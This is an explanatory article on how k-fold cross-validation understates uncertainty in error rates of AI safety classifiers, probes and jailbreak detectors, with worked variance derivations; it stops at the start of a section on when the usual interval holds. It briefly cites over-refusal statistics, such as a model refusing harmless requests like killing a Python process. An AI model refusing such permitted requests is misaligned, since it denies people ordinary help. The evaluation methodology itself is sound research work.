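# Nested cross-validation and confidence intervals for AI safety evaluation scores

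## K-fold scores and their confidence intervals

K-fold cross-validation estimates how often a classifier will make mistakes on new cases when labelled cases are scarce. An evaluator divides the labelled cases into K equal parts and trains the classifier K times, each time leaving out a different part and counting the mistakes on it. Developers of AI safety tools often score their classifiers this way, on a few hundred prompts or conversations. A confidence interval shows how far the resulting estimate may plausibly lie from the true error rate.

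The usual confidence interval around a k-fold score is often too narrow, partly because the K training runs share most of their data. Another cause is that the labelled cases may be related, as when twenty of them are rewordings of one attack. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, proposed nested cross-validation, which holds out one further part of the data to measure how much the score really varies. This often corrects the error caused by shared training data, but by itself it does not correct the error caused by related cases, because it assumes that the cases are independent draws from a single source.

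### The scores at issue

A safety classifier is a model that sorts content into harmful and harmless. Some classifiers take text or images as input. Others, called probes, take the internal activations of the model they monitor. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained probes on seven reasoning models to predict, while a model was still reasoning, whether its final answer would be harmful. Users of a safety classifier want to know its error rate, the share of new content that it labels wrongly.

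Detectors of adversarial prompts have the narrower job of flagging jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, or prompt injections, which are hostile instructions planted in material that a model reads. In *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of two language models and scored them by 5-fold cross-validation, using 240 prompts for one model and 400 for the other. Their best result on the 240 prompts was an F1 score of 94.5%. (F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are jailbreaks with the share of jailbreaks that are flagged.) They reported no confidence interval. If the score were a plain accuracy, the usual 95% interval would be about ±2.9 percentage points.

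Another kind of score measures how often a finished model, such as a chatbot ready for release, wrongly complies with harmful requests or wrongly refuses harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports both rates. Without a system prompt, the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% (± 0.73%) of harmful requests. In the consumer app, it refused 0.34% (± 0.06%) of benign ones. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of language models, reports similar figures for XSTest, a set of prompts that pairs safe requests with unsafe ones. Llama-3-8B refused 4.22% of the safe prompts, which include questions such as "How do I kill a Python process?"

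Unlike the other two, the finished model is not trained on the test prompts, so the evaluator has no folds to make and no shared training data to account for. The same holds for a detector with a separate test set. *PIDS-Bench (2026)*, a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, gives one trained detector a false alarm rate of 1.24% on ordinary benign prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.70% to 1.62%. The interval comes from a bootstrap, which redraws the scored examples at random 10,000 times and recomputes the rate each time. This method does not involve nested cross-validation, though related prompts can still make the interval too narrow.

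### From labelled items to a k-fold score

An item is one labelled prompt, conversation or transcript on which an evaluator scores a system. The item loss is the penalty for that item, here 1 for an error and 0 for a correct result, so the average item loss is the error rate. A person or another model must decide what counts as an error, which is harder for some scores than for others. In *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff*, two automated judges agreed almost perfectly about wrongful refusals (a correlation of 0.990) but poorly about harmful compliance in borderline responses (0.356). A confidence interval computed from one judge's losses does not account for such disagreement.

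Suppose a team has 500 labelled prompts, some attacks and some harmless, and wants to know the error rate of a detector that it trains on them. The team shuffles the prompts and splits them into 10 folds of 50. It trains the detector on the 450 prompts in folds 2 to 10 and records the loss on each prompt in fold 1. It then trains a new detector from scratch on everything except fold 2 and records the losses on fold 2. After ten rounds, every prompt has exactly one loss, from a detector that was not trained on it. If 50 of the 500 losses are errors, the k-fold score is 50/500, or 10%.

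Setting 100 of the 500 prompts aside as a test set and training once on the other 400 would have wasted labels. The detector would have had fewer examples to learn from, and an error rate of 10% on 100 test prompts has a 95% margin of error of about 5.9 percentage points, more than twice the margin with 500 independent test prompts. A single split is simpler, though, and would be the better choice with tens of thousands of prompts.

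Collecting more labels is often impractical. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students annotated and experienced attorneys checked, at an estimated cost of about $2 million. *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) lists the scarcity of good training data among the main difficulties in image safety. In machine learning more broadly, more than half of the most used data sets on OpenML, a public repository, have fewer than 1,000 items, according to *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026).

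Eve and colleagues also measured how much repeated splitting steadies a score. They repeatedly drew random training and test sets from the same data, a method closely related to k-fold cross-validation, and asked how large a single test set would have to be to give an equally steady score. On real data, 20 splits gave a score as steady as one from a test set up to about 11 times larger. K-fold cross-validation therefore makes good use of scarce labels, but it is hard to work out how precise the resulting score is.

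### The usual interval

Suppose the team could repeat the whole exercise a thousand times, each time with 500 fresh prompts from the same source. The score would vary, perhaps 9% one time and 11.5% another. The standard deviation of these scores is the standard error, the typical distance between a score and the average. The team has only one set of prompts, so it has to estimate the standard error from the losses it already has.

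If e₁, …, eₙ are the item losses and ē is their average, the usual estimate, in the form that Bates and colleagues give, is

SE = √[ Σ(eᵢ − ē)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

This is the usual formula for the average of n independent measurements. When every loss is 0 or 1, it reduces to approximately √(ē(1 − ē)/n). For the invented detector, that is √(0.1 × 0.9/500), or about 1.34 percentage points.

A confidence interval extends from the score by a multiple of the standard error, and for a 95% interval the multiple is 1.96, a quantile of the normal distribution:

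ē ± 1.96 × SE

The detector's usual interval is therefore 10% plus or minus 2.6 points, or 7.4% to 12.6%.

The "95%" describes the method over many repetitions. If the team repeated its exercise a thousand times and computed an interval each time, about 950 of the intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually contain it is the coverage, and the stated share, here 95%, is the nominal coverage. If a method's nominal coverage is 95% but its actual coverage is 80%, its intervals miss the true value 20% of the time, which is four times the 5% that readers expect.

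NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed list of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The detector's interval is about the wider universe, which includes prompts that the team has not collected as well as the 500 that it has. "The true value" could still mean the error rate of the one detector trained on all 500 prompts, the average error rate over detectors trained on many such sets, or the average over the ten detectors that the team happened to train.

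The formula has a small defect unrelated to training. It relies on a normal approximation, which is less accurate for losses of 0 and 1 when there are few items. In simulations with 100 independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals covered the true value 92.5% of the time. When the system makes no errors, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the system could never fail. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which corrects for both problems. For 50 errors in 500 items, the Wilson interval runs from 7.7% to 12.9%, barely different from the formula's interval, so the normal approximation explains little of the invented team's trouble.

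*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. Some papers report a range that looks like a confidence interval but isn't one. For example, *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) reports each 5-fold average with the standard deviation across the folds, which measures how much scores vary between folds and has no stated coverage.

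### What a narrow interval does to a decision

Suppose the organisation that will deploy the hypothetical detector requires an error rate below 13%, and approves a detector when the whole 95% confidence interval is below that limit. The upper end of the usual interval is 12.6%, so the detector passes.

If the score varies more from one sample of prompts to the next than the formula implies, the confidence interval will be too narrow. Bates and colleagues simulated data sets of 90 observations with 1,000 features each, a hard case for any classifier, and fitted a standard type of logistic regression. Intervals that should have missed the true error rate 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to bring the miss rate down to 10%.

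Nobody knows the right factor for the invented detector, and with 500 prompts it may well be smaller. If it were 1.6, the interval would run from 5.8% to 14.2%. The score would still be 10%, but the organisation could no longer rule out an error rate above its limit, so the detector would not pass.

The same arithmetic shows how often bad detectors pass. A detector with a true error rate of exactly 13% should fail. On 500 prompts it makes 65 errors on average, but it passes under the organisation's rule if it makes 51 or fewer. If the usual standard error were right, that would happen between 3 and 4 times in 100. If the score varied 1.6 times as much, it would happen about 13 times in 100, and the test would be less strict than the organisation believed.

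That factor comes from a deliberately awkward simulation. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, looked for the same shortfall in about 1,800 real tabular data sets, using three common learning algorithms. Nominal 95% intervals from 5-fold cross-validation contained the reference value only 55% of the time. This figure does not carry over directly to the interval described above, because Roth scored classifiers by AUC, a measure of how well they rank positive cases above negative ones, and computed the standard error from just the five fold scores instead of from the individual items. A multiplier of 1.96 is too small for five scores, and using the appropriate larger one raised coverage to 70%. The reference value was also an estimate, from the held-out half of each data set, and so was about as noisy as the score being tested. Even a sound interval would have contained it only about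 88% of the time, some 18 points more often than Roth's intervals did with the larger multiplier.

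## Deciding what the interval should cover

Whether an interval is too narrow depends on which error rate it is meant to contain, so an evaluator has to choose one. The invented detector has three candidate error rates. They are usually close together, but people need them for different purposes, and the k-fold score estimates some better than others.

### Three error rates

Write D for the n labelled items in hand, f_D for the model that a training method produces from them, and ℓ for the loss on one item. The error of the fitted model is the average loss of f_D on new items (x, y) from the same source:

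error of the fitted model = E[ ℓ(f_D(x), y) | D ]

E is an average, and the bar means that D stays fixed while the new item varies. For the invented team, this is the error rate that the detector trained on all 500 prompts would have on an unlimited supply of new prompts.

A different set of 500 prompts would have produced a different detector with a different error rate. The average error of the training method is the mean of those error rates over all the data sets of n items that the source could have supplied:

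average error of the training method = E[ error of the fitted model ]

The k-fold test error concerns the K models that cross-validation trains along the way. If f₋ₖ is the model trained without fold k, then

k-fold test error = (1/K) Σₖ E[ ℓ(f₋ₖ(x), y) | D ]

If the team could test on unlimited fresh prompts, it might find (using invented figures) that its final detector has an error rate of 9.4%, that detectors trained on other sets of 500 average 10.1%, and that its own ten cross-validation detectors average 10.3%. The score of 10% is an estimate of each of these error rates.

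Someone deploying the detector needs the error of the fitted model, because users will interact with that model. Someone judging whether logistic regression is a good way to train detectors needs the average error, since other people will apply the method to other prompts. Luo and Barber (2024) observe in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* that researchers often treat the two errors as the same. A researcher may claim that logistic regression performs well on a problem and support the claim with the test score of one fitted model. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) say in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* that even researchers proposing new confidence intervals often don't state the target.

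Few evaluators need the k-fold test error itself, because they normally discard the K models. Its appeal is technical, because Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, proved a central limit theorem for the k-fold score centered on that error.

The team's ten detectors also learn from slightly less data than the final one, 450 prompts each instead of 500. According to the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), the k-fold score on average equals the average error when training on the smaller number of prompts, which is usually a little higher than when training on the full set. K-fold scores therefore tend to be slightly pessimistic.

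The gap between the fitted model's error and the average error depends on the training method. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues regard it as negligible for confidence intervals when a method's error converges faster than 1/√n as the sample size n grows. For flexible methods with many features, such as random forests, the gap can be substantial. Let β be the average amount by which the loss on a new item changes when the evaluator drops one training item. Luo and Barber show that the expected gap is at most 2nβ for a method with no randomness of its own. To guarantee an average gap below one percentage point with 500 prompts, β would have to be below 0.00001. This means that, on average, dropping one training prompt could change whether the verdict is right for fewer than 1 in 100,000 new prompts. The gap may still be small when β is larger, but the bound no longer guarantees it.

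Luo and Barber also proved that the average error is very hard to certify without assumptions. They considered tests that can run the training method any number of times but use no other information about it, and that wrongly approve a bad method at most 5% of the time, whatever the method and the data. Such a test has almost no power unless the labelled items far outnumber the items in one training set. By their formula, with the invented team's 500 prompts and 13% limit, even a training method that never produced an error would pass less than 6% of the time. Any useful interval for the average error from so few prompts has to assume that the training method behaves reasonably regularly. The error of one fitted model is much easier to estimate if the evaluator has kept some items out of its training, but a team that trains its final detector on all 500 prompts has no such items left.

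### What the k-fold score tracks

One might expect the k-fold score to be most informative about the fitted model, since both come from the same data. Bates and colleagues proved that this is wrong for ordinary least squares, which fits a linear formula by minimising the sum of squared differences between labels and predictions. They assumed that each label is a linear function of the item's features plus normally distributed noise,

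y = xᵀθ + noise,

where θ is the vector of true coefficients and the noise has the same variance σ² for every item. The loss is the squared difference. Under these assumptions, once the features of the n items are given, the k-fold score is statistically independent of the fitted model's own error.

The fitted model's error on new items depends on the data only through the fitted coefficients, θ̂, because the distance between θ̂ and the true coefficients, θ, determines that error.

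On the other hand, adding the same linear function of the features, xᵀκ, to every label does not change the k-fold score. The coefficients in each of the K refits shift by κ, so the predictions on the left-out items shift by the same amount as their labels, and the errors stay the same. Setting κ = −θ̂ turns the labels into the residuals from the full fit, y − xᵀθ̂, so the k-fold score depends on the labels only through those residuals.

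A classical result shows that, with normal noise, the residuals are independent of the fitted coefficients given the features. Since one quantity depends only on the residuals and the other only on the coefficients, the two quantities are also independent given the features.

If a second team collected new labels for items with the same features and cross-validated on those, its score would therefore be as informative about the first team's model as the first team's own score. In a simulation with 100 observations and 20 features, Bates and colleagues found a correlation below 1% between the cross-validation score and the fitted model's error, and a correlation of 8.5% between the score and the k-fold test error.

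The k-fold score is still useful to someone deploying the model. It estimates the average error, and the fitted model's error is usually not far from that average. But it cannot reveal whether this particular model turned out better or worse than average, and an honest interval has to allow for both. If X stands for the features and Err_X for the fitted model's error averaged over the noise in the labels, then

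E[(score − error of the fitted model)²] = E[(score − Err_X)²] + E[Var(error of the fitted model | X)]

The last term is the price of aiming at the fitted model.

The size of the last term depends on the number of features, p. Bates and colleagues worked mainly in the proportional limit, where n and p grow together and n/p approaches a constant above 1. For normally distributed features, the last term then shrinks like 1/n, while the variance of Err_X shrinks like 1/n². The fitted model's error therefore typically differs from the average by about 1/√n. The sampling error of a k-fold score is of the same order, so more data do not make the last term negligible. The correlation between the score and the fitted model's error tends to zero.

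If p stays fixed while n grows, the two variances shrink like 1/n² and 1/n³. The fitted model's error then differs from the average by only about 1/n, which soon becomes negligible compared with the score's own error of about 1/√n. A detector with five features and 50,000 prompts would have practically the same interval for either target.

The formulas behind these rates give an average error of about 1.25σ² for the simulated case of 100 observations and 20 features. The fitted model's error varies around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.09σ². Differences in the features alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.01σ², so nearly all of the variation comes from noise in the labels.

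Safety detectors do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because their labels and losses are usually 0 or 1 and most training methods penalize large coefficients. Bates and colleagues had to rely on simulation for logistic regression without a penalty. The correlation between the score and the fitted model's error was again small, though larger than for least squares, and the score estimated the average error slightly more precisely than the fitted model's error. The choice of target made little difference to coverage, and the usual 90% interval missed both targets more than 10% of the time. With 100 observations and 20 features, it missed the fitted model's error 18% of the time and the average error 17% of the time. In an easier version of the problem, the figures were 14% and 12%.

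Penalties weaken the result somewhat. Bates and colleagues repeated the linear simulation with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared coefficients. The correlation stayed small under a light penalty but reached 15% under a heavy one. They guess that a penalised model overfits less, so the left-out items are more like fresh data. Even so, a correlation of 15% means the score accounts for only about 2% of the variance in the fitted model's error.

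Some safety probes are quite close to this setting. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses ridge regression on labels of +1 and −1 to detect benchmark contamination, where a language model has seen the test questions during training. The probe in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) is further away, because it is a penalised logistic regression with 8,192 inputs and only 100 items. With so few items, least squares without a penalty has no unique solution, and a correlation measured with 20 features may be a poor guide.

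The nested cross-validation interval is designed to cover the error of the fitted model. Bates and colleagues chose this target because they found a way to estimate from the data how far the k-fold score typically lies from the fitted model's error, and knew of no similar way for the average error. In the linear model, the k-fold score typically lies farther from the fitted model's error than from the average error, so the interval is somewhat cautious for a reader who wants the average error. The target suits the hypothetical team because the team intends to deploy its detector.

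### What the evaluator trains on the folds

All this assumes that the evaluator trains something on the labelled items. For a safety classifier, a probe or a detector of adversarial prompts, the evaluator fits the weights and perhaps a threshold, the score above which the system flags an item. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, with a threshold set so that the system refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. An evaluator can also use the labelled items to choose the threshold, but then has to choose it again for each fold.

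The same goes for anything else computed from the items. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026), a study of probes for mistakes in an AI agent's use of software tools, each round of 5-fold scoring has its own weights and standardisation, which puts all the features on a common scale. Eve and colleagues count every such step, including any tuning, as part of the training method, as long as it uses only the training data.

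The average error of the training method is taken over probes trained on different sets of prompts, all attached to the same fixed language model. If the developer updates that model, its activations change, and the old interval no longer applies.

A refusal test of a finished model involves no training. The "model trained without fold k" is the same chatbot for every k, so the three error rates are identical. If an evaluator divides 400 responses into ten folds of 40 and averages the ten error rates, the result is exactly the number of errors divided by 400, so nested cross-validation has nothing to correct.

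Evaluators of finished models therefore use simple formulas. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), which tested whether attack success depends on the user's apparent location, shows bands of ±1.96 binomial standard errors for 400 responses, or about ±4.9 percentage points at a success rate of 50%. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences against jailbreaks, uses the Wilson interval because several of its rates are close to 0 or 1.

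Both studies used ready-made automated judges to decide whether responses were harmful, so the judges added no training overlap. The interval covers the rate that the judge would report on an unlimited number of new responses, which may differ from the rate that people would report. Collecting more responses would narrow the interval but would not bring the judge closer to human opinion. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* reports a check of 10% of the replies, in which agreement was lower for the models that attacks defeated most often. The lowest Cohen's κ was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Each value is based on only about 80 replies, so small differences between models mean little.

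In the mixed case, the chatbot is finished and was not trained on the evaluation items, but the team has fitted the judge to them. Suppose a chatbot answers 500 harmful requests and people label every answer as harmful or harmless. The team then trains a small judge on those labels, or takes a ready-made judge and picks the threshold that best matches them. If the team reports the share of the same 500 answers that the judge flags, each verdict depends partly on the labels of the other 499 answers, and the usual standard error ignores this. Fitting one threshold leaves little room for overfitting, but a judge with thousands of weights could reproduce the 500 labels almost perfectly and still do badly on new answers.

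If the team only wants to know how often the chatbot gives harmful answers, it can average the human labels and leave the judge out. If the judge will label further answers that nobody will check, the team needs folds. The judge is then the system under test, so everything above about fitted models applies to it, and an item loss of 1 means it disagreed with the human label. The team should refit the judge, including its threshold, without each fold in turn. Alternatively, it can fit the judge on one set of answers and use it on a separate set, which removes the overlap.

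### What published error bars cover

Nobody appears to have counted how many safety classifiers rely on k-fold scores. In healthcare, fewer than 14% of 10,963 machine-learning studies reported using cross-validation, according to figures that Eve and colleagues cite. Recent safety papers report k-fold scores mostly for small data sets. Developers with thousands of prompts usually use fixed test sets, as do some smaller studies.

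In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks and that informed the ones Google now uses in Gemini. They used three datasets with no prompts in common: a training set to fit the weights, a validation set to choose the threshold and the best of 100 training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and a test set to measure the reported errors. This design is meant to estimate the fitted probe's error on deliberately unfamiliar material, such as prompts of more than 900,000 tokens for a probe trained only on short ones. K-fold cross-validation on the training data could not have estimated that error, because the held-out prompts would also have been short.

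To compare two probe designs, Kramár and colleagues randomly resampled the training runs and counted how often the best run of one design beat the best run of the other. Their chosen probe beat a design found by automated search 51% of the time, which is about what chance would produce. This calculation accounts for variation from the training runs' random starting points. It doesn't measure how much the result would change with new prompts, because the training and test prompts stayed the same throughout.

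Some papers use folds only for preliminary work. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026), 5-fold cross-validation selects the layer and other settings of a probe for insecure code, and the final score comes from a fixed set of 152 samples. Probes on five models had accuracies between 72% and 77% on that set. At 75%, the usual 95% interval for 152 samples is about ±6.9 points, so these scores give little basis for ranking the five. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* also has a fixed test set, and uses 5-fold scores within the training set to check stability.

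A fixed test set does not guarantee that the test items are new. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested detectors in 12 combinations, each using different data sets for training and testing. In two of these, some test prompts had also appeared in the development data, so the paper reports a separate comparison without them. Splitting the data again does not add new items either. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) repeated its evaluation on fresh random partitions of the same pool and warned that they were not an independent data set.

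Papers that do rely on k-fold scores report their uncertainty in several ways. *From Behavior to Mechanism* uses 100 prompts that set values against each other. A judging process labelled 42 of the 100 responses as derailing, and the probe had to predict which ones. The researchers measured the probe's accuracy with five-fold cross-validation and chose the penalty strength using further folds inside each training set. This is nested cross-validation for tuning, which does not produce an interval. To test significance, they shuffled the labels and reran the whole procedure 200 times per layer. A low p-value from this test is good evidence that the probe has found some real signal, but it does not show whether the true accuracy is 65% or 80%. Even the usual interval would be about ±8.5 points for an accuracy of 75% on 100 items.

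*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026), a study of harmful requests written as poetry, reports a standard deviation over 25 fold scores for one of its safety probes. The scores come from five balanced samples of 244 items, each divided into five folds of about 49 items. If accuracy were 80%, chance alone would give the fold scores a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points, while the usual standard error for all 244 items would be about 2.6 points. The reported spread describes single folds, so treating it as the standard error of the average could be badly misleading.

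The standard deviations in *Excess Separability* can mislead in the opposite direction. The evaluation divides the same items into folds five times, with a different random shuffle each time, and the standard deviation measures how much the score changes between shuffles. It can be close to zero even when the score is far from the true value. If the invented team had happened to collect 500 unusually hard prompts, all five shuffles might give an error rate near 14%, about four points too high.

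## Why the usual interval is too narrow

The usual standard error formula assumes that the 500 item losses are independent. In a k-fold run they are not, because the k models share most of their training data and each item is used to train some models and test another. The correlation between any two losses may be tiny, but there are so many pairs that their covariances can together account for more than half of the score's variance.

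### The variance of a k-fold score

The variance of an average of n losses is the sum of the covariances of all pairs, including each loss with itself, divided by n²:

Var(ē) = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ)

For the invented team's 500 prompts, the double sum has 250,000 terms. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, showed that the whole sum depends on just three numbers. They assumed that the items are independent draws from one source and that the order of the training items makes no difference to the model. Relabelling the items within a fold, or relabelling the folds, then changes nothing about how the losses vary together. In the notation of Bates and colleagues, the three numbers are:

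- a₁, the variance of one item loss
- a₂, the covariance of two losses in the same fold
- a₃, the covariance of two losses in different folds

Let m = n/K be the number of items per fold. Each loss pairs once with itself, m − 1 times with other losses in its fold, and n − m times with losses in other folds. The double sum is therefore na₁ + n(m − 1)a₂ + n(n − m)a₃, and dividing by n² gives

Var(ē) = a₁/n + a₂(m − 1)/n + a₃(n − m)/n

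The usual formula in effect keeps only the first term. With ten folds of 50 prompts, the weights on a₁, a₂ and a₃ are 0.002, 0.098 and 0.9. Covariance between folds therefore adds 450 times as much to the variance of the score as an equal amount of variance in a single loss.

### Where the covariances come from

Losses in the same fold come from the same trained model. If one of the team's detectors has a true error rate of 13% instead of 10% because of an unlucky training set, all 50 prompts in its fold are more likely to produce errors. Once the training set is fixed, those 50 prompts are independent draws, so their losses are correlated only through the shared model's true error rate. Therefore, a₂ equals the variance of a fold model's true error rate across training sets and cannot be negative.

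This covariance would exist even if no data were reused. Bengio and Grandvalet simulated an ideal case with ten independent training sets, each with its own independent test set, and fitted a linear model with 30 features to each training set. Over 100,000 repetitions, the variance estimate that left out correlations was too low on average, even for large samples.

The covariance between folds, a₃, has two causes. The first is that the training sets overlap. With ten folds, any two training sets of 450 prompts share 400, and a poor batch among those 400 harms both detectors. The second is that, for any two folds, each helps train the detector tested on the other. A mislabelled prompt probably counts as an error when it is left out, and it also misleads the nine detectors that train on it, which raises a₃. An unusual attack may lower a₃, because the detector that never saw it probably misses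 it, while the other nine learn from it and catch similar attacks. With only two folds, the training sets do not overlap, but a₃ is still not zero because each half trains the model tested on the other half.

In principle a₃ can be negative. The limits Bengio and Grandvalet derived, −a₁/9 to a₁ for ten folds, are too wide to be much use. Yousef (2019), in *Estimating the Standard Error of Cross-Validation-Based Estimators of Classification Rules Performance*, expects a positive value because models trained on similar data should behave similarly. Bates and colleagues also regard positive values as typical.

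How much a₃ matters depends on the data. In a second simulation, Bengio and Grandvalet split the variance of a 10-fold score into its three parts, again for a linear formula with 30 features. a₃ contributed a large share in small samples, but in larger samples nearly all the variance came from a₁, because every training set led to almost the same model. They then drew about 5% of the items from a distribution with 100 times the variance of the rest. With these outliers, a₃'s contribution remained comparable to a₁'s even with 20 training items per feature.

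### The size of the shortfall

The usual standard error comes from the spread of the losses around their own average. If μ is the expected loss, then

E[Σ(eᵢ − ē)²] = E[Σeᵢ²] − nE[ē²] = n(a₁ + μ²) − n(Var(ē) + μ²)

The μ² terms cancel. Dividing by n(n − 1) gives the expected value of the squared standard error:

E[SE²] = (a₁ − Var(ē))/(n − 1)

Now write c for the average covariance over all pairs of different items, which is [(m − 1)a₂ + (n − m)a₃]/(n − 1). The variance of the score is a₁/n + c(n − 1)/n, and substituting this into the previous line gives

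E[SE²] = (a₁ − c)/n = Var(ē) − c

On average, the squared standard error is too small by exactly c. This reflects a general fact that Afendras and Markatou (2016) state in *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures*, that the sample variance of equally correlated measurements estimates their variance minus their covariance. Positive correlation moves all the losses up or down together, which does not change their spread around their own average.

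Some evaluators instead take the standard deviation of the K fold averages and divide it by √K. The same algebra applies, with fold averages in place of losses. The covariance between two fold averages is a₃, so the squared standard error is too small by a₃, as Yousef proved. This version does account for a₂, because a fold average already includes the effect of the shared model. With ten folds this helps little, since only about a tenth of the pairs of items lie within a fold. The estimate is also much noisier, because it uses ten numbers instead of 500.

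To see how large the effect can be, suppose that the invented detector has a₁ = 0.09 (0.1 × 0.9) and a₂ = a₃ = 0.0003. The correlation between any two losses is then only 0.0033. This value of a₂ also means that the true error rates of detectors trained on different sets of 450 prompts have a standard deviation of only about 1.7 percentage points.

| Pairs of losses | Terms in the double sum | Contribution to the variance |
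|---|---|---|
| Each loss with itself (a₁) | 500 | 0.000180 |
| Same fold (a₂) | 24,500 | 0.000029 |
| Different folds (a₃) | 225,000 | 0.000270 |
| Total | 250,000 | 0.000479 |

The true variance is 2.66 times the usual estimate of 0.00018, so the true standard error is 2.19 percentage points instead of 1.34. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 estimated standard errors on each side, which is only 1.20 true standard errors. If the score is roughly normal, the interval contains the training method's average error about 77% of the time, ignoring the slight overestimate of error from training on 450 prompts instead of 500. With the correct standard error, the interval would run from 5.7% to 14.3%.

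When every pair has the same correlation ρ, the true variance is a₁/n multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With 500 prompts, a correlation of 0.0033 matters because the formula multiplies it by 499. If ρ stayed the same, collecting 1,000 prompts would make the usual interval worse, because the factor would rise to 4.3. In practice ρ falls as the training sets grow, and the usual interval improves only if ρ falls faster than 1/n.

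Bates and colleagues found almost the same ratio in a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features. Only four of the features influenced the label, and the best possible classifier would have had an error rate of 20%. They used logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets most of them to zero. The true variance was about 2.65 times the usual estimate. For a normally distributed score, that alone would produce the 31% miss rate of their nominal 90% intervals, so it explains practically the whole failure. With 90 observations, an average correlation of about 0.018 is enough to cause an underestimate this large.

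### No unbiased estimate from a single run

Adding the missing terms requires estimating a₂ and a₃ from the losses, and Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no formula can do this without bias under every distribution. The core of the proof concerns quadratic estimators, which are weighted sums of products eᵢeⱼ and include the usual squared standard error.

The expected value of a product depends on the pair. It is a₁ + μ² for a loss times itself, a₂ + μ² for two losses in the same fold, and a₃ + μ² for two losses in different folds. If an estimator puts total weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ on these products, its expected value is

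w₁(a₁ + μ²) + w₂(a₂ + μ²) + w₃(a₃ + μ²)

An unbiased estimator must equal the true variance whatever the values of a₁, a₂, a₃ and μ. Matching the first three requires

w₁ = 1/n, w₂ = (m − 1)/n, w₃ = (n − m)/n

and these weights sum to 1. But the true variance contains no μ², so the weights must also sum to 0. No set of weights can do both.

The usual estimate meets the second requirement but not the first. It gives a₁ the correct weight of 1/n, but it gives the covariances a total weight of −1/n instead of the (n − 1)/n they have in the true variance.

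The problem remains when every loss is 0 or 1. The variance of such losses depends on their mean, with a₁ = μ − μ², so an estimator can use the average loss to supply the μ. But the weights on a₂ and a₃ must still sum to (n − 1)/n, and cancelling the remaining μ² would require them to sum to −1/n.

Bengio and Grandvalet expanded other smooth estimators as power series in the losses. All terms except the second-order ones introduce quantities that do not appear in the variance, so they cannot help estimate it.

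Bengio and Grandvalet showed that the 500 losses from a 10-fold run can be split into uncorrelated parts: 490 comparisons within folds, 9 comparisons between folds, and one overall average. The comparisons can be used to estimate only how much comparisons vary, and the variance of the average cannot be estimated from a single average. Reshuffling the same prompts into new folds does not help, because it does not produce an independent second average.

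The theorem is about "universal" estimators, which are unbiased under all distributions. Extra knowledge can make an unbiased estimate possible. For example, in the simulation with ten independent training and test sets, a₃ is known to be zero, which removes one of the equations, and Bengio and Grandvalet constructed an unbiased estimator. Similarly, Afendras and Markatou point out that when measurements are equally correlated, anyone who knows μ², the variance or the covariance can estimate the other two without bias.

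The theorem also applies only to estimates computed from the losses of one ordinary k-fold run, including 2-fold and leave-one-out cross-validation. In *A U-Statistic Estimator for the Variance of Resampling-Based Error Estimators*, Fuchs, Hornung and colleagues (2013) studied a different score, the average loss over every possible choice of g training items and one test item. They found an unbiased estimator of its variance whenever n is at least 2g + 2. This condition fits the proof above, where the obstacle was μ², because two separate groups of g + 1 items provide two independent losses whose product has an expected value of exactly μ².

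The condition limits the training set size g. With 500 prompts, g can be at most 249, so the score describes detectors trained on less than half of the data. K-fold cross-validation always trains on at least half, so it doesn't meet the condition for any K. There are also far too many splits to compute them all, so in practice an evaluator would have to sample them at random.

The theorem rules out only unbiased estimates, so an estimate with a small bias could still give good intervals. Bengio and Grandvalet warned that no theory guaranteed a small bias in finite samples. Bates and colleagues read the result as a reason to use more than a single run of cross-validation, as their nested procedure does.

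### When the usual interval is right

Bayle and colleagues, however, proved that the usual interval's coverage converges to the nominal level as n grows, provided that the training method is stable and the target is the k-fold test error, which is the average true error rate of the K models trained during cross-validation.

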